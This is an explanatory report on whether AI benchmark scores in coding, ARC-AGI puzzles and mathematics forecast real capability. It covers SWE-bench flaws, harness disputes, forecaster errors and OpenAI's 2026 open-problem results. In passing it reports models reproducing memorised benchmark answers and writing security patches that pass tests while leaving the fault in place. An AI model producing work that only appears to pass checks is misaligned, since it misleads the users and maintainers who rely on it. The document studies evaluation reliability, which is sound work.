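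GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models, and this lowered its ranking. METR estimated the length of task that each of the five models completes half the time, and GPT-5 came second based on automated tests but joint last based on maintainers' decisions. These estimates are rough, though Claude 4.5 Sonnet came first on both. The evidence that merge rates rose more slowly than test scores is weaker. The difference was 9.6 points a year, but most of it disappears when METR includes only models that were the best available at their release.

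METR doesn't claim the gap shows that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch. Any request for changes counted as a rejection, even if the agent could have made them quickly. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they normally rely on, and might have recognised some of the old human patches.

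### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where a valid patch had failed the tests. OpenAI found a much bigger problem when it looked at the hardest part of the benchmark.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 tries. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the problems had flaws serious enough to make them extremely difficult or impossible to solve from the description.

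- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix doesn't need. In one problem the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a fix that uses another name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One original patch had fixed three issues, and the tests cover all three, but the model sees only one.
- The other 5.1% had assorted problems.

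The two findings are compatible. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, which are the most likely to have bad tests. METR's sample was small and not random. OpenAI's 59.4% is 82 problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, and the remaining problems may contain more flaws.

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) relaxed tests that seemed too demanding and regraded the patches that had failed them. Many of these patches then passed, although no model had made a new attempt. So the tests make scores too low as well as too high, and METR's figure of 24 points may slightly overstate the gap because METR counted every failed patch as one that maintainers would reject.

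A model that failed all 82 flawed problems could score at most 83.6%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. OpenAI suspected that models solved some of these problems because they had seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added about six points to its score. On one, its reasoning included details from the project's published release notes, such as the name of a new option that the tests required but the issue didn't.

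OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) and test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some problems. Given only a problem's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix with the correct line numbers. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and said gains no longer reflected real improvement in software development.

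That conclusion is convincing for the most recent gains. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and flaws and leaked answers could account for a change that small. It is much less convincing for the earlier climb from around 50%, because the share of patches that METR's maintainers would merge also rose from the oldest model to the newest.

OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-Bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an OpenAI audit from later in 2026, estimates that about 30% of the new benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The top score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Since the best model failed fewer than 20% of the tasks, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass.

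Repairing such a benchmark takes a lot of work. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on suspected faults. They discarded 89 of the 200 flagged tasks, edited 68 and left 43 unchanged.

### How much code AI writes

By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at some companies. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The company's average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024.

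Neither figure measures how much more Anthropic got done, because code can be longer than it needs to be and somebody still has to decide what to build. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that the company estimates Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Anthropic also sells Claude and knows it better than most customers do, so its figures are a poor forecast for an ordinary firm.

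*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on about 700 firms up to March 2026 to compare firms that adopted AI early with those that adopted it later or not at all. After firms adopted AI agents, their developers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. But the number of finished issues and projects did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Reviews took longer and led to more requests for revision. The extra code was waiting for people to check it, a step that SWE-bench Verified leaves out.

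AI code that gets through review usually doesn't need fixing soon afterwards. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed thousands of merged pull requests from popular open-source projects in the first half of 2025. Within 30 days, 3.7% of those by AI agents needed a fix, compared with 2.3% of those by people. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' pull requests. In most cases, the agent that had made the mistake also wrote the fix. However, these merges may have involved less scrutiny than METR's maintainers applied, because an earlier study found that 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review.

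Maintainers also get a lot of AI code they don't want. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that pull requests maintainers had flagged as low-quality AI work became more common from mid-2025 and peaked in May 2026. Projects rarely merged them. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains a widely used terminal library, estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests he receives. He writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that within about a year AI fixes went from being plainly wrong to "pretty much landing in the right ballpark."

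Models still write patches that pass tests without solving the problem. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious security holes in 2026. The models rarely blocked every known exploit without changing how the program behaved, and some of their patches passed the tests but left the underlying fault. The researchers picked complex cases, so models should do better on ordinary bugs.

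### Whether the scores were wrong or early

Whether the scores forecast well depends on what someone used them to forecast. A manager who expected the tools of spring 2025 to save experienced developers a third of their time was wrong, at least for large projects that the developers knew well. Any later savings came after developers moved to newer models and to agents that could work on their own for longer. Someone who expected AI coding tools in general to speed up such work was probably early by about a year, if METR is right about the direction of change.

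For all five models in METR's study, including one from September 2025, the benchmark score overstated how often maintainers would accept the model's patches. Nobody has repeated the study with models from late 2026, so it's unknown how much of the gap remains, though related evidence suggests that some does. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, not all of which involved programming. None of the models met Epoch's standard for its employees, including the two that lead its index of benchmark scores.

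But the maintainers' decisions would also have been a poor forecast of how useful the models were to developers. By the maintainers' standard, 2025 models could produce an acceptable patch for only about a third of the issues, even after the adjustment. Yet in the second half of that year, many developers were already turning down work that paid $50 an hour because they would have had to do it without such models. A developer can reject a bad patch, ask for another or finish it by hand, so a model can be useful even when most of its first attempts aren't good enough to merge.

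## The three ARC-AGI tests

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified partly because models had memorised some of the answers. In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet designed a benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, to make such memorisation useless. Each puzzle follows a different rule, none needs language or specialist knowledge, and official scores come from puzzles the makers keep private. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the makers define as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

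The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 and ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. The makers intended each version to be easy for people and hard for the AI systems of the time. They also tested some models on more than one version, so we can check directly how well a model's score on one version predicted its score on the next.

### From grid puzzles to games

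Versions 1 and 2 have the same format, described in *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test taker then has two tries to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, every first grid has several blue shapes on a black background, and every second grid has the same shapes with the largest turned red. The right answer is the new grid with its largest shape turned red.

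Version 2 has harder rules, often with several steps. People take about 30 seconds to solve a version 1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for a version 2 puzzle, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

Version 3 consists of 135 turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. Each game has several levels, and the first is deliberately easy.

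In a game called cd82, one key turns a container and another dips it in paint. The player has to discover that the aim is to copy a small target picture by turning the container the right way before dipping it. Eight of the 11 people who tried it finished all six levels. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had seen what both keys did by its sixth move. It never connected the keys with the target picture and scored 0%.

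### OpenAI's o3 on versions 1 and 2

Language models made little progress on version 1 at first. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much computing power, it scored 87.5%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) puts the cost per puzzle at $26 for the lower score and $4,560 for the higher one, using prices updated a year later. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced version 2, had estimated $200 and $20,000. Paying a person to solve a puzzle would cost about $5. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, so the model had already seen the format.

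In the same post, Chollet forecast that o3 might score under 30% on version 2, even with a lot of computing. When version 2 came out, The Decoder reported that o3 scored only about 4% on its low setting. OpenAI released a different version of o3 to the public in April 2025. On its medium setting, that model scored 53% on version 1 of the test and 3% on version 2. A forecast that it would score the same on both tests would have been 50 points too high, although the format was the same.

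Version 2 was also hard for people. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, the average person scored 60%, which is still 20 times the released o3's score.

The 3% score was a poor guide to how long version 2 would stay hard for AI. Chollet and colleagues report that by late 2025 Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. The company Poetiq raised this to 54%, at $31 per puzzle, with a harness that made the model check and revise its answers. IntuitionLabs reports 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro, the latter from March 2026, when version 2 was a year old.

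### Version 3 in six months

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the games on 25 March and claimed that humans score 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. The table lists the leading scores since then, all obtained with the foundation's minimal harness.

| Month, 2026 | Model | Version 3 score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4 |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 |
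| Early July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 |

In July, ARC Prize still described the games as "hard for today's AI". Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this run cost $18,817 for the 55 private games, or about $342 per game, while the run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098. ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

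These scores could have led people to expect too much of AI or too little. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on version 2 in July, and anyone who expected it to do about as well on new puzzles of another kind would have overestimated its score by 85 points. Anyone who concluded from the March to May scores that the games would last for years was wrong within months. Version 1 lasted about five years, version 2 one year, and version 3 just over five months.

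Near-zero scores at launch are weak evidence of how long a test will stay hard for models, because the makers look for tasks that people find easy and current models fail. Every version was therefore likely to start near zero. Bowman described a more severe form of this problem in tests made from a model's own mistakes.

Version 2 scores also predicted version 3 rankings poorly, at least among models below the very top. In ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of official scores, Grok 4.7 has 61.4% on version 2 and 10.1% on version 3, while Inkling 2 Small has 81.7% and 2.6%. The version 3 scores come from different harnesses, so small differences between them mean little.

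ARC Prize, which makes the tests, also made a mistaken forecast. Version 3 counts the actions a player takes, and ARC Prize says that before the launch, "we hypothesized that action efficiency would remain a dividing line between humans and AI." It expected that even a model that could finish a game would need far more trial and error than a person. But with OpenAI's memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model has learned how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

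### How the scoring widened the gap

The headline comparison of 100% with 0.26% owed something to the scoring rules. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the model needs *a* actions, the model's score for the level is

(h/a)²,

up to a cap of 1.15. A model that needs 100 actions where people need 10 gets 1% for the level, not 10%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth of the score and the last contributes a third.

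A model that finished every level with twice as many actions as people would score 25%. In *momom2's Shortform*, forum user momom2 argues that the test's makers designed the scoring to guarantee high human scores and penalize anything below them.

The squaring can't explain the scores of early 2026, though. The foundation stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level, so a model that barely finished every level would still score (1/5)², or 4%. Models that scored half a percent must have failed most of the levels.

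The human figure is more misleading. "Humans score 100%" means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game completed it, not that a typical person completes them all. On the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, people completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%), according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

The baseline for actions also excludes people who did not finish the level. At first it was the second-best player's action count. In April the foundation changed it to the median, partly because one lucky run could set the standard. The change raised scores by about half a point, and several models had scored less than half a point in total before it.

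### The dispute over harnesses

The foundation's harness gives every model the same short prompt and no tools, because the makers wanted to measure the model's ability and not the skill of the people who had prepared it for the games. They had evidence that such preparation can make scores misleading. A team at Duke University built a harness after seeing three of the games, and it raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one game in the public set. On another, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

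OpenAI objected that the minimal harness took away abilities its models normally have. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The model could still see its past moves and short notes about them, but the harness dropped the oldest moves and notes when the record grew too long.

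OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. By that comparison, the model was not far behind an ordinary person in July, while the official leaderboard showed it at 7.8% on the harder private games.

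Chollet largely accepted the objection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses made for the benchmark but allows general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now publishes a score for each kind of setup.

The difference remained large for GPT-6 Astra. It scored 96.7% with OpenAI's memory features on and its adjustable reasoning off, but 62.7% with the minimal harness and reasoning at the maximum. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports a bigger difference for Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% officially and 99.95% with the company's general-purpose agent software. Strands has an interest in that result, but The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the same model also completed every level with an Nvidia harness.

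The official July scores therefore largely measured the setup. It's harder to judge how far this applies to the spring scores of under 1%. ARC Prize had studied 160 replays and found that models sometimes finished a level without learning how the game worked. That could be a weakness in the models, but in GPT-5.5's case it is also what one would expect from a model that loses its reasoning after each move.

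But better memory doesn't account for the whole rise. Many news reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. With the minimal harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, so the models themselves had also become much better at the games.

The choice of harness can also reverse a ranking. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its provider's features and 70.3% without them. Claude Fable 5.2 led the minimal-harness ranking with 81.2%, but its best official score is 97.7%. Scores with the providers' features are more useful for choosing a model for ChatGPT-style products, because customers get those features too. The minimal harness better shows how well a model manages with only the notes it chooses to write.

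### Whether the skill carries over to other games

The makers believe that companies trained their models on large numbers of puzzles like those in versions 1 and 2, perhaps without meaning to. The makers present the puzzles to models as grids of numbers, without saying in the prompt which colour each number stands for. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think nevertheless used the benchmark's colours in its reasoning, for example calling 3 green and 6 magenta. Its training data evidently included a lot of ARC-AGI material. If training of this kind raised scores on version 2, it would help explain why those scores forecast performance on version 3 so badly, since version 3 had a new format.

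Something similar may have happened with version 3 once its format was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Witness, a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Claude Opus 5 also improved on Opus 4.8 on Witness, but by far less than on ARC-AGI-3, where the score rose from 1.5% to 30.2%. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a puzzle that combined rules in a less familiar way.

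Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though he can't tell from his benchmark what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, one of the makers of ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game may be an isolated lapse, and that Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Both agree that Opus 5 improved on Witness overall. The ARC-AGI-3 gain therefore correctly forecast an improvement on other puzzle games, but its size was a poor guide to how large that improvement would be.

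### What the makers conclude from a solved version

The tests' makers have never treated a high score as proof of AGI. In 2024 Chollet wrote that o3 wasn't AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. ARC Prize called GPT-6 Astra's result meaningful progress towards more general ability, but pointed out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems outside the games. Mike Knoop, the foundation's other co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet."

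Results elsewhere support their caution. GPT-6 Astra gained 55 points on ARC-AGI-3, but The Next Web reports that it scored 61, the same as the model it replaced, on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks.

The makers claim that their tests detected important changes early. They say version 1 marked the arrival of models that reason before answering, and progress on version 2 tracked the improvement that made coding agents useful. The timing fits, and the jump in version 1 scores did signal that o3 was a different kind of model. But the makers linked version 2 to coding agents afterwards, and a software company couldn't have used a score on coloured grids to predict how much time the agents would save.

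In 2024, Chollet proposed a different sign of AGI, that it would become impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, solving one version of ARC-AGI is weak evidence of AGI as long as someone can create such tasks for another version. People can still create them to some degree, since even the leading models miss some of the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam.

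The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will test whether models can come up with new ideas. Most people find that hard too, so a low score would be weaker evidence of a gap between people and AI than a low score on the first three versions, unless the new tasks require a kind of invention that ordinary people find easy.

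## Mathematics from contest problems to open problems

Mathematics has thousands of unsolved problems that call for new ideas. But most of the scores people quote for AI in mathematics come from problems with known answers. People used those scores to forecast how AI would do on open problems, and in October 2026 OpenAI released enough results to check those forecasts.

### MATH and the forecasters

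*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American high-school contests, 5,000 of them set aside for testing. One problem asks how many different pairs of marbles Tom can choose if he has a red one, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones. A program grades each solution only on its final answer, which is 7 for this problem.

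The best model scored 6.9%. For comparison, the team gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and no calculator. One who disliked mathematics got 8 right, and one who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18.

Larger models were beating most language benchmarks at the time, but Hendrycks and colleagues doubted that size would be enough for this one. Their smallest GPT-2 model, with 0.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), scored 5.4%, and their largest, with 1.5 billion, scored 6.9%. The score rose about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in size. At that rate, reaching 40% would take about 26 more tenfold increases, or roughly 10³⁵ parameters, the figure the team gives. They called this impractical and said the field would probably need new algorithms.

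Jacob Steinhardt, one of the benchmark's makers, then commissioned forecasts. From August 2021, professional forecasters competed for prize money by predicting the best MATH score on 30 June of each of the next four years. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares their first prediction with the result. The later results come from *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) and *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus.

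| Date | Forecast made in 2021 (%) | Best score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7 | 50.3 |
| June 2023 | 21 | 69.6 |
| June 2025 | 52 | 94.8 (by the end of 2024) |

The first forecast was almost 38 points too low. Google's Minerva, the model that scored 50.3%, came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the forecast would have looked more accurate, but it would still have underestimated progress. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the best score in 2026. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of their predictions for 2026.

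Steinhardt thought the 2021 forecasts were too optimistic, and he suspects that most AI researchers would have guessed even lower. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were far too hard for models.

Hendrycks and colleagues were right that bigger copies of the same models wouldn't be enough, and that claim has held up better than the forecasts. Minerva had extra training on 26 billion tokens (pieces of words) of mathematical text, so its score didn't come from size alone. Methods also changed. In 2021, models did worse when they wrote out a solution before answering, but Steinhardt credits part of the 2023 gain to training on step-by-step solutions. Still, it was wrong to conclude that 40% was a long way off, since models reached it within about 15 months.

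Forecasters did better after seeing the first forecast miss. Steinhardt published his own forecast for June 2023, and the result was slightly below the middle of his forecast.

### Olympiad medals

Problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad are much harder than most in the MATH benchmark. Contestants get six problems, each worth seven points, over two days. Every answer must be a written proof, often several pages long, according to Scientific American, so guessing the right final number earns little credit.

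Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, enough for a gold medal (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). Google had given its system extra thinking time, good solutions to earlier problems and general hints about the contest. Other models were still far behind. xAI's Grok 4 scored 11.9%, according to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*.

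A year later, the contest no longer separated the best systems. Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (RedNote), announced perfect scores of 42 in July 2026. Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The companies got the problems after the contestants had finished, and Xiaohongshu says the rules banned any human help. Deedy Das, an American investor, then gave the problems to four other models, including one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, and reported that all four also scored 42.

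Epoch AI designed another benchmark, FrontierMath, to sit between contests and research. Mathematicians wrote several hundred new problems for it and kept nearly all of them private. The first three tiers range from undergraduate to early graduate level. In 2025 Epoch AI added a fourth tier of 50 research-level problems. Models solved under 2% of the problems when the benchmark came out in November 2024. In December 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 solved 40.3% of the first three tiers and 14.6% of the fourth.

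A forecast of AI's research ability based on that 14.6% would have been much lower than one based on the Olympiad golds. But even FrontierMath's hardest problems have answers that their writers know and a program can check, so a model can sometimes give the correct answer without being able to prove it.

### Whether contest skill would carry over

There were good reasons to doubt that success on contest problems would carry over to open problems. An Olympiad problem has to be short enough for a gifted teenager to finish in an afternoon, and the contestant knows that a solution exists and needs only school-level techniques. A researcher may spend years on a statement that turns out to be false. Some professional mathematicians could not win an Olympiad gold, so even people can have one skill without the other.

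Epoch AI's *Daniel Litt AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* is an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, recorded when the 2025 Olympiad golds were the latest results. By then AI had settled a few open problems, which Litt rated about as hard as an easy or middling Olympiad problem that a strong student could solve in a couple of hours. If he was right, the models had solved open problems of contest difficulty and hadn't moved beyond contest mathematics. But Litt had already said that AI might settle some mildly interesting conjectures within a year.

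*Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, revisits a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By summer the prediction seemed to have failed, though the post concedes that the case was more ambiguous than it first appeared.

OpenAI's Olympiad team took the opposite view. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, they said they had avoided tools built specially for contests and relied on general reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and on letting the model think for longer. They expected these methods to work on other tasks where answers are hard to check. An OpenAI researcher quoted by the programmer Simon Willison said the company's o1 model thought for seconds and the Olympiad model for hours, with plenty of room to go further. If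 thinking time was the main limit, there was no obvious reason for progress to stop at problems that take a person an afternoon.

An early test of the two views was inconclusive. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set First Proof, ten research problems that they had already solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes these as unlike contest problems because each needs a complete argument in a specialised field and only experts can tell whether it is correct. The rules banned mathematical help from people, but OpenAI's models had received feedback from experts, so it was hard to tell how much of the work was the models' own.

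Stronger evidence came in August, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented new results on ten open problems, produced by an internal version of the company's Astra model. The computing needed to find all ten solutions would have cost a customer about $2,000.

### 372 problems in one day

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. An unreleased model produced them in attempts at about 4,000 problems. Most of the results each came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium product.

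*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains several of the theorems, including one about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The relevant zeros all lie in a vertical strip, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they are all on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the strip's edge. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which rules out zeros in a quarter of the strip. The number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined proving this without also proving the full hypothesis. OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure, so it probably took far more than three hours of computing.

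Another theorem settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. No algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers.

The model also proved the Unique Games Conjecture. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an approximation even slightly better than a standard method gives is extremely hard.

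These problems are larger than contest problems. The zeta proof is 199 pages long, and the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had spent much of her career trying to prove the Unique Games Conjecture. The model also couldn't assume that the statements were true, since the result was a counterexample in 78 of the 372 cases (21%).

### Proofs that a computer checks

Open problems don't come with an answer key as benchmarks do. OpenAI instead used Lean to check many of the results. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model writes a proof so that a computer can check every step. Leech and colleagues count complete Lean proofs for 42% of the 372 problems.

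Lean can establish that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that the Unique Games Conjecture had a Lean proof that apparently no person had understood. Moshkovitz could not read the manuscript without help from AI. Some of its citations were irrelevant, and the central construction was unlike anything she had seen.

Somebody still has to check that the formal statement in Lean means the same as the original problem. For the zeta result this is easy, because the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function.

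The manuscripts without Lean proofs are more likely to contain ordinary mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three of them less than a day after the release because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues report that another 14 needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level.

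Turning a written proof into Lean used to be slow work for specialists. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* (2026) reported in November that AI's ability to do this was changing mathematics.

### A success rate of 9%

Results on 372 problems out of about 4,000 give a success rate of 9.3%. Leech and colleagues' percentages allow a finer breakdown.

| Result | Problems (approx.) | Share of the 4,000 (%) |
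|---|---|---|
| Any solution or progress | 372 | 9.3 |
| Full solution | 234 | 5.9 |
| Solution of special cases | 100 | 2.5 |
| Complete Lean proof | 156 | 3.9 |

(The last row overlaps with the others.) A forecast that a perfect Olympiad score would carry over to the open problems would have been about 90 points too high. But that gap is a nearly meaningless measure of how far the model fell short, because people chose the two sets of problems in opposite ways. Olympiad setters look for problems that some teenagers can solve in the time allowed. A problem counts as open only if everyone who has tried it has failed, so the human baseline on the 4,000 is necessarily zero. Like the tests Bowman warned about, a list of open problems is built from past failures, but here the failures are those of mathematicians, and the model still made some progress on one in eleven.

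The rate also depends heavily on which problems OpenAI chose and how long the model worked on them. Leech and colleagues compare it with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, for which the company used far more computing. A list of easier open problems would have given a higher rate, and a list of only the most famous ones might have given a lower rate. The results behind the 9% include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI models had ranked as the most important in mathematics, so the model's successes were not limited to minor questions.

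A 91% failure rate, which would be disastrous in a clinic or a law firm, does little harm in mathematics as long as a computer can check the proofs, because a failed attempt wastes only computing time. The same model would be much less useful if experts had to read every attempt to find the good ones.

### How good the forecasts were

People who took the Olympiad golds as a sign that AI would soon do original mathematics were right, and most of the mistaken forecasts were too cautious. The 2022 MATH forecasts were far too low, and the January prediction about journals was in doubt by the summer.

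Litt's assessment is harder to fault, because he was describing the models of the time and may well have been right about them. He also expected AI's abilities to stay uneven, and they have. Humanity's First Exam appeared the same autumn as the Unique Games proof, and the best models still missed some of its easy questions about pictures.

The doubters were right that contests and research differ, but those differences were a poor guide to how long the gap would last. OpenAI's team was closer on that point, but this doesn't show that its explanation was correct, since the company has published little about how it trained the October model. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, argues that the model could be a real step towards general intelligence, or could merely exploit Lean and artificial training data in a field where a computer can check the answers. His complaint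 that the failure rate was unknown is wrong for the problems as a whole, since OpenAI reported how many it had tried. But he is right in his main objection that the 372 results are weak evidence about work whose quality no program can check.

Besides finding proofs, research mathematicians choose which questions to ask and explain the answers so that others can build on them. The explanations in the October manuscripts were poor, judging by Moshkovitz's experience, and people had already posed the problems. The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

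The main weakness of this case as evidence about benchmarks is that the systems changed between the test and the task. The October model came more than a year after the model behind OpenAI's gold-level score in 2025, and Minerva was older still. Measuring how well an Olympiad score forecasts success on open problems would require giving the 2025 models the same 4,000 problems. They might have solved 5% of them or almost none. The gold medals were a correct sign that the field was moving fast, but that forecast was about later models and depended on the companies continuing to improve them.

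Olympiad scores can't now be used to forecast how the top systems will rank either. At least six systems had perfect scores on the 2026 problems, so a mathematician couldn't tell from the contest which of them would help most with an open problem.

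## Trend lines carried forward in time

The forecasters who guessed too low on the MATH benchmark could use any evidence they liked. Forecasters can also fit a curve to past scores and extend it. If the curve plots scores against the computing used in training, it predicts what a larger model will score, but not when anyone will build it. Plotting scores against release dates gives a date for a future score, provided that companies keep improving their models at the same pace.

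### GPT-4's coding score, forecast in advance

OpenAI forecast one of GPT-4's scores from training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model. HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass the tests. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI measured the pass rates of smaller models, none with more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted the formula

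−(average of ln p) = αC^(−k),

where p is the pass rate on each problem, C is the compute, and α and k are positive constants.

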